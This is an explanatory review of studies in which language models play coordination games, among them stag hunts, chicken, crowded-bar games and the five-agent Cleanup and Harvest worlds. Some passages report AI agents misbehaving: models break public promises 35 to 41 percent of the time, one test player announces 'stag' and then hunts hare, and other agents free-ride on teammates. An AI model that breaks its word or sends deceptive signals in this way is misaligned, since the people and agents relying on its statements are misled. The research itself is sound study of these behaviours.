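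Tewolde and colleagues prove that each type of mechanism, in a suitable form, can support an outcome that everyone prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. This creates a cooperative equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the stag hunt mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the mechanism only has to make players confident enough to choose it.

Repetition does this by making the loss from a failed attempt smaller relative to the gain from a successful one. Suppose that two players with the stag-hunt payoffs of 5, 0, 3 and 3 expect to play five rounds. A player who tries stag once and switches to hare if the partner doesn't cooperate earns 25 with a partner who does the same, and 12 with a partner who always hunts hare. Always hunting hare earns 15 with either partner. The cutoff belief therefore falls from 0.6 in a single round to 3/13, or about 0.23.

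A mediator can remove the risk completely by hunting stag for both players if both delegate, and hunting hare for the one who delegates if only one does. Delegating then earns 5 if the other player also delegates and 3, the payoff for hunting hare, if not. A contract can also remove the risk by requiring a hare hunter to pay 3 to a partner who hunted stag. But the theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, so players may still ignore the mechanism if they expect each other to.

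### When a promise makes things worse

Cobben and colleagues tested simpler versions of some mechanisms by adding a few sentences to their stories. In one version, the other player has sent a message saying that it will cooperate, and in another, it has signed a binding contract to do so. The models did not exchange any messages or contracts.

In chicken, these additions made crashes much more common. Across six models, both players went straight in 6 percent of cases without any addition, 26 percent with the message and 38 percent with the contract. The models may still have been reasoning well, since going straight is the best response if the other driver really has to swerve. But the researchers told both players the same thing, so each relied on the other to swerve, although neither had promised to.

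The same promise should help in a stag hunt, because it raises the player's belief above the cutoff. In Chicken, the players need advice that gives them different roles, as a traffic light does when it stops one driver and lets the other go.

The largest improvement in Cobben and colleagues' tests came from a mediator that privately recommended the cooperative action to each player. It raised the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 31 percentage points across the six games, which shows that models often follow advice to cooperate. The mediator could not act for the players, unlike the one in Tewolde and colleagues' tests.

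### Strategy or recognition?

Models can still recognise a game when its name is removed. When Kundu and colleagues described the prisoner's dilemma by ranking the outcomes instead of giving points, the models usually filled in the standard textbook payoffs and then calculated with them. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it appears so often in their training data.

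Recognising a game doesn't determine how a model plays it. Cobben and colleagues asked models to identify the type of game in their scenarios. GPT-5.2 was right 96 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 97 percent, but GPT-5.2 reached mutual stag hunting only 31 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Llama 3.2 3B's cooperation probably had little to do with understanding the game, since it reached mutual stag hunting 79 percent of the time but identified only 11 percent of the games, which is worse than guessing among six types.

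A better test is to change the payoffs and see whether the model's choices change in the right direction. Kundu and colleagues did this for the prisoner's dilemma. When they increased the benefit of cooperation, the similarity needed for cooperation under their theory fell from 50 percent to 20 or 10 percent. Three of the five models began to cooperate fully or almost fully at similarity scores between 10 and 30 percent, which suggests calculation and not just memory. The equivalent test in a stag hunt would be to increase the value of a hare from 3 to 4, which would raise the cutoff belief from 0.6 to 0.8.

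**The story.** Cobben and colleagues also replaced each story with a bare table of payoffs and the labels "Action A" and "Action B". In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation nearly disappeared. Claude 4.5 Opus went from 98 percent mutual cooperation to none. In chicken, the average success rate rose by only 2 points, perhaps because the crash is just as obvious in the table. In the stag hunt, the effect depended on the model:

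| Model | Both stag, with story | Both stag, table only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 1% |
| Average of 14 models | 59% | 48% |

The story seems to have made a fairly easy problem harder for Claude 4.5 Opus. The Llama models and Qwen3 8B apparently relied on the story to work out which action was the good one.

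**Labels and order.** Llama 3.2 3B probably ignored the payoffs in the bare tables and kept choosing the same label. It matched its partner every time in games where the players only had to choose the same thing, but failed every time in games where one action was plainly best for everyone. Its 1 percent result in the stag hunt is therefore not evidence of caution.

Cobben and colleagues tested whether the order of the options mattered only in the pure coordination games, where players need only to match. Shuffling the order lowered the success rate by 10.5 points on average. The drop was 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 21 points for Qwen3 30B. Many models had been coordinating partly by choosing the first option. A similar habit in stag hunts could raise or lower how often models choose stag, depending on which action is listed first.

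Kundu and colleagues first told models only that they were a certain percentage similar to their opponent. Some models took this to mean a general resemblance, others a correlation between answers, and others a shared way of choosing at random. The researchers rewrote the prompt to say that the agents were similar in how they reasoned. Even then, small changes to the prompt affected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemma 4 31B cooperated fully at high similarity, but it cooperated only at a difference of 0 percent when the prompt described the same scores as differences. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that supposedly came from random coin tosses, which carry no information about how a partner will play.

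**Personality.** Researchers can also tell a model what kind of player to be, as Justus and Baber did with their cautious and bold prompts. Tewolde and colleagues note that prompts for a prosocial personality can increase cooperation, but only if the people deploying the models choose to use them. In a stag hunt, a bold personality can lower a model's payoff if too few partners hunt stag.

Describing the game as chicken or as a snowdrift may also affect what models choose, even though the payoff ordering is the same. Models that swerve to avoid a crash in chicken may be less likely to shovel the snow in the snowdrift game.

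## Language models in groups

In a group of three or more, a language model has to estimate how many others will cooperate, not just whether one partner will. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested groups of two to ten models in stag hunts, games like the snowdrift game, and grid worlds. Some of their results conflict, partly because the researchers gave the models different instructions.

### A stag hunt with reversed choices

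In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in stag hunts with two, three or five players. The hunt succeeds if at least M of the N players hunt stag. Each stag hunter earns 4 if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while each hare hunter always earns 2. In the main experiments, all the players in a game were copies of one model. They chose in a fixed order, and each could read the public reports of those who had already chosen. A game lasted up to four rounds.

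Since 2 is halfway between 0 and 4, a player should hunt stag if there is at least an even chance that M − 1 others will too. If each of the others hunts stag independently with the same probability, the cutoff belief p* in a group of five is:

| Stag hunters needed (M) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p* | 0 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues call the all-hare equilibrium risk dominant whenever M is at least 2. But with five players and a threshold of three, stag is risk dominant under three of the four rules for larger groups described earlier, and the fourth gives a tie.

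The prompt and the turn-taking both made stag hunting more likely in this experiment. The prompt gave each model the goal of helping the group coordinate on the best equilibrium. Taking turns removes much of the risk. With a threshold of three, even if the first two players choose hare, the third can safely choose stag, because the last two will see that they can reach the threshold by joining.

The researchers then made some of the players unreliable. Whenever one of these players made a choice, a program reversed it, and the model wrote a justification for the new choice. The researchers did not tell the players how many of them were unreliable, or which ones.

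The reversed choice also counted as the model's move in the game. The public report was therefore false about the model's original choice but true about the move it made, so later players were right to believe it. The experiment is closer to a hunt in which some people do the opposite of what they intend than to one in which they lie. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a test of misleading communication would have to change the report without changing the action.

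These are the results for five players and a threshold of three:

| Unreliable players | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts that would have succeeded with the original choices | 97% | 78% |
| Hunts that succeeded | 97% | 12% |

Arithmetic explains most of the fall in success. If all five players choose stag and the hunt needs three, it still succeeds when two choices are reversed but fails when three are. In general, if all N players choose stag and the hunt needs M of them, it succeeds with up to N − M reversals, so stricter thresholds leave less room for error.

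The reliable players chose stag less often as the number of unreliable players rose, but they still chose it too often. They earned an average of 1.70 per round with three unreliable players and 1.44 with four, whereas always hunting hare would have earned them 2.

The effect of group size is unclear, because only the two-player games included a version with no unreliable players. In those games, five of the seven models always earned the maximum of 4.

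### Do the models have a cutoff?

Liu and colleagues also compared the reliable players' choices with the cutoff p*. Their simplest rule estimates how likely the others are to hunt stag from the share of stag reports so far in the round, and predicts stag if the estimate is at least p*. This rule matched 83 percent of 2,852 choices, and two versions that also used earlier rounds matched 85 percent. The best rule for GPT-5.2 matched 96 percent of its choices, while every rule matched about 62 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's.

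These matches don't show that the models form such estimates. Liu and colleagues warn that we can infer a player's belief from its choice only if we assume that the player follows the cutoff rule, which is still in question. A model that tends to help the group might choose stag whatever its estimate. If most choices are stag, a rule that always predicts stag will also match most of them.

The rule can also lead to a bad choice when players take turns. Suppose one of the first three players has reported stag. The fourth player's estimate is 0.33, below the cutoff of 0.39, so the rule predicts hare. But if the fourth player chooses stag, the fifth can complete the group of three by doing the same.

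### Stag hunts with and without talking

Groups without these advantages can do much worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) used a four-player stag hunt that succeeds only if everyone cooperates. Success is worth 10 to each player, a hare is worth 3, and p* is 0.67. The players chose simultaneously and were told to maximise their own scores. Groups of four different models never cooperated, while groups made up of two pairs of related models had a cooperation rate of 52 percent. Letting each player first broadcast a single word raised these rates to 97 and 100 percent respectively.

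*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) reports far more cooperation without any messages, in a game that looks harder. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played for 20 rounds. Each player earned 20 if all ten hunted stag and 12 for hunting hare, so p* is 0.94. The players learned only how many had chosen hare in the previous round. The groups earned an average total of 2,082, with later rounds counting for slightly less.

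Ilami and Heydari call this near-optimal. Under the same weighting, a group would earn 2,566 by always hunting stag and 1,540 by always hunting hare. The groups therefore got only about halfway from the worse equilibrium to the better one, though this is still very different from never cooperating.

Several things could explain the difference. Ilami and Heydari told their players in the prompt that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on stag. Their players were also identical, and had 20 rounds instead of three to recover from a bad start. The two experiments differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

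Messages help only if the players can rely on them. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, included a player in the four-player game who always announced "stag" and then hunted hare, so the hunt could never succeed. The other three players chose stag 98 percent of the time in the first round, but this fell to 43 percent in the second round and 38 percent in the fifth.

Qwen and Llama usually kept trying for stag, while Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good. The models that persisted averaged 0.45 per round and those that switched averaged 2.42, while always hunting hare would have earned 3. GPT-4o gave up on stag permanently in every four-player trial but in fewer than half of the trials with five or six players, so it doesn't fit El Mir and colleagues' description of these behaviors as stable types.

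In another test, without the liar, El Mir and colleagues let each player see only two of the other three players' messages. The hunt succeeded 5 percent of the time when they told the players about this restriction and every time when they didn't. They conclude that the restriction made players suspicious of the messages they couldn't see. But the prompt that didn't mention the restriction also left out the number of players. In groups where everyone saw every message, the same change in the prompt raised success from 70 to 100 percent. Hidden messages can't explain that increase, so the wording probably also caused part of the difference in the restricted groups.

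### Crowded bars

The El Farol game is named after a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. Its best responses resemble those of the snowdrift game. Staying at home is like shovelling, because someone has to do it but each player would rather someone else did.

In Ilami and Heydari's version, each of ten players either stays at home, which always earns 1, or goes to the bar, which earns 10 if at most six go and loses 2 otherwise. A player should go only if at least four others stay at home. The best possible total over 20 rounds is 821, with six players at the bar each time. The groups earned 192 when they knew only the previous attendance, and 125 when they could also see what every other player had done. They would have earned 128 if everyone had always stayed at home, and would average the same by randomising as in the mixed equilibrium.

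More information made the outcome worse because the players reacted to it in the same way. Ilami and Heydari found that players tended to avoid whatever they had seen the others do. If ten players see that the bar is crowded and all stay away in the next round, it will be empty, and then they may all return.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, report similar trouble in smaller groups. In one comparison, four agents each decided whether to request a resource that could serve only two. An agent won a point by requesting when at most two requested, or by holding back when more than two requested. Otherwise it lost a point. Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller models in 53.8 percent. Four agents each deciding by a fair coin toss would overload it in 31.25 percent of rounds.

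The coin toss is a sensible standard for avoiding overloads, but these agents were told to maximise their own points. If all four request with the same probability, requesting and holding back earn the same points on average when that probability is about 0.65. The resource is then overloaded 57 percent of the time. The smaller models therefore did about as well as we would expect from selfish players with no way to coordinate.

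Mori and Johnson also warn that size may not explain the larger models' results, because the runs differed in other ways, including the personalities in the prompts. Personality had a large effect. In groups of three sharing a resource with room for one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25 percent of rounds and optimistic agents in 89 percent.

Public promises are also unreliable in such games. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that nine models broke their promises 35 to 41 percent of the time in a volunteer's dilemma, with no clear trend as groups grew from three to ten.

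### Five agents and hidden rules

In these games, the models knew the payoffs and chose between two actions. OpenSocialJax, the suite in which Guo and colleagues vary the rules of Cleanup and Harvest, is a harder test. In each episode, five agents play together for five trials of up to 400 steps each. The map and hidden rules stay the same throughout the episode, so agents can use what they learned in earlier trials.

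The agents can't talk or see each other's scores. Each sees only the part of the grid around it and keeps notes. After each trial, it shortens the notes to a list of lessons, which it carries into the next trial along with a record of the rules it has discovered and summaries of earlier trials. The instructions say that only the apples or points an agent earns itself count towards its score.

In OpenCleanup, the hidden rules are the recipes for the cleaning tools. In OpenHarvest, apples have five possible colours and three stages of ripeness. For each colour, one stage is worth a full point and the others are worth less. Agents learn which stage is worth the most by eating the apples.

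Guo and colleagues tested eight models in teams of five copies: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Each team played three episodes of each game, with three random seeds setting the map and the rules.

For the Schelling diagrams, the researchers gave copies of GPT-6-Luna the group-minded and self-interested roles described earlier. The group-minded role included a willingness to give up apples and time for the team. Self-interested agents were not forbidden to clean. They ran three episodes of every mixture and averaged the returns over all five trials.

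The payoffs in OpenCleanup follow the pattern of the snowdrift game, with greed but no fear. An agent with four group-minded teammates earned more if it was self-interested, but a lone group-minded agent earned more than the members of an entirely self-interested team. In OpenHarvest, self-interested agents earned more whatever the mix of teammates, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

We would therefore expect some agents to clean the river while others leave it to them, and no agent to keep holding back in the orchard.

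### Who cleans the river

In OpenCleanup, the effective number of cleaners fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, which was still learning how to make the tools. Total cleaning and returns suggest that the Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B teams were dividing the work. The GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash teams cleaned and earned less in later trials, which suggests free-riding.

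In the second trial of one GPT-6-Luna team, one agent ate 39 apples without ever entering the river, while another cleared 49 pieces of waste, spent 114 steps in or beside the river and ate nothing. The agents shared a model, but their different positions and memories could lead them into different roles.

However, the second agent's choice was not a best response. It earned nothing, the same as if nobody had cleaned. A lone cleaner does better by stopping in time to eat some of the apples.

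The agents' experience may also have misled them about the value of cleaning. In one GPT-6-Sol team, an agent ate 12 apples in the first trial and 44 in the second, when it left the cleaning to others. It noted that harvesting had worked well. But the second trial was easier for everyone, because they already knew the map and some of the tool recipes. GPT-6-Sol teams ate their first apple after an average of 145 steps in the first trial and 74 in the later ones. An agent that stopped cleaning after the first trial could therefore earn more even if stopping had not helped it.

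*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) found much less specialisation among language models in a game where a group's guesses have to add up to a hidden number. Some people kept the same guess throughout a game, which left fewer players to coordinate, but no language model did this. As groups grew, coordination often worsened more for the models than for people. The OpenCleanup agents may have found roles more easily because they could watch their teammates work and remember who did what, while the models in this game saw only the group's result.

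### Emptying the orchard

Every team in OpenHarvest ate its orchard bare before the end of the trial, though teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents kept theirs alive much longer than teams of other models did. After the first trial, one Claude agent decided never to take the last three apples in a patch. The Claude teams' orchards lasted longest in the second trial, but from the third trial on, nearly all the agents concluded that others would eat whatever they left. The agents were all copies of the same model, and they might all have done better if they had kept holding back.

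Claude's higher return came only partly from this restraint:

| Model | Payoffs it had discovered | Apples eaten at the best stage | Points per apple | Return per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76% | 72% | 0.84 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 78% | 52% | 0.73 | 10.2 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 63% | 42% | 0.66 | 8.9 |

Dividing return by points per apple gives about 16 apples per trial for a Claude agent and about 13.5 for a GPT-6-Luna agent. Claude ate roughly 19 percent more apples and earned 27 percent more points from each, so more than half of its advantage came from eating apples at the right time. Knowing the rules was not enough for this, since GPT-6-Sol had slightly more of the payoffs right than Claude did but timed its eating less well.

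### Mixed teams

Guo and colleagues also tested mixed teams with one agent from each of five models: Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6-Sol. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek and Qwen nearly stopped. The mixed team ate more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But Claude earned far less than it did with copies of itself, and the agents that cleaned the least gained the most.

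Guo and colleagues conclude that one cooperative agent can sustain the public good at its own expense. But Claude's choice may have been in its own interest. In a snowdrift game, a player whose partners won't shovel does better by shovelling, even though the partners gain more. The experiment didn't test what Claude would have earned by cleaning less, so we can't tell whether it was making a sacrifice.

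Claude also had help from its teammates. In its notes from one episode, it wrote that three of them were lightening the waste, work that the researchers' measure of cleaning doesn't include.

In OpenHarvest, Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow because it observed that others took most of the ones it left. Its return fell to about the level of the other models, and the orchard ran out as quickly as it did when those models played in their own teams. This corresponds to fear in a Schelling diagram, because an agent that holds back alone loses apples without saving the orchard.

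### Models that don't adjust

Claude changed its behaviour when its teammates changed, but Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found little adjustment in a simpler game. Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put a total of 120 into a shared pool. If they fall short, they lose everything they have kept with a known probability. When that probability is at least one half, everyone giving 20 and everyone giving nothing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Each player would still prefer the others to give more, as in the snowdrift game.

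Four of the five models gave about 20 whenever there was any risk. Four also contributed when there was no risk, although contributing could then only cost them money. Several could identify which strategy paid more at a given risk, but hardly changed what they gave.

The models also responded poorly to their partners. A player should contribute nothing if the five others give nothing, because its own 40 units can't reach the target, or if they all give the maximum, because their 200 units are enough. No model did so consistently.

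This habit of giving an equal share works well among copies of the same model but leaves no room for error. If everyone gives exactly 20 except one player who skips the last round, the pool is 2 short. At a risk of 0.9, each of the other players then keeps an average of only 2 units instead of 20.

The instructions may explain part of the difference from OpenSocialJax. In their basic prompt, Huynh and colleagues told the models that the group must reach its target and hinted at an equal split. More neutral wording did not reduce contributions at zero risk, but telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced them for most models. Guo and colleagues always gave their agents a similar instruction, and the agents could also learn from five trials with the same teammates.

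### How much do the diagrams predict?

The OpenSocialJax diagrams get the general direction right, since cleaning became concentrated in fewer agents and restraint in the orchard didn't last. But the diagrams leave out important differences, such as whether a team with few cleaners is dividing the work or free-riding. They also average over five trials, so they can't show an agent learning to clean less or giving up on restraint.

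The curves also compare two instructions, not two fixed ways of playing. A self-interested agent may clean if it expects cleaning to get it more apples. The lack of fear in OpenCleanup therefore means that a group-minded agent did better than members of a self-interested team. We can't infer from this what would happen if the other four agents never cleaned.

All the curves come from runs with GPT-6-Luna, which ate almost half of its OpenHarvest apples before they reached their best stage. A group-minded agent may have earned little because it managed the orchard badly, as well as because others took what it left. With Claude Opus 5.5 in both roles, the gap between the curves might be smaller, or even reverse when enough teammates hold back. OpenHarvest would then look more like a stag hunt, and Claude's restraint among copies of itself would be easier to explain.

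Finally, each point on the curves comes from only three episodes. The researchers used the same three combinations of map and rules for every mixture, which makes the comparisons fairer. But if one unusual map accounts for the gap between C(0) and D(0) in OpenCleanup, other maps could have fear as well as greed, so a lone cleaner on those maps would do better to stop cleaning.
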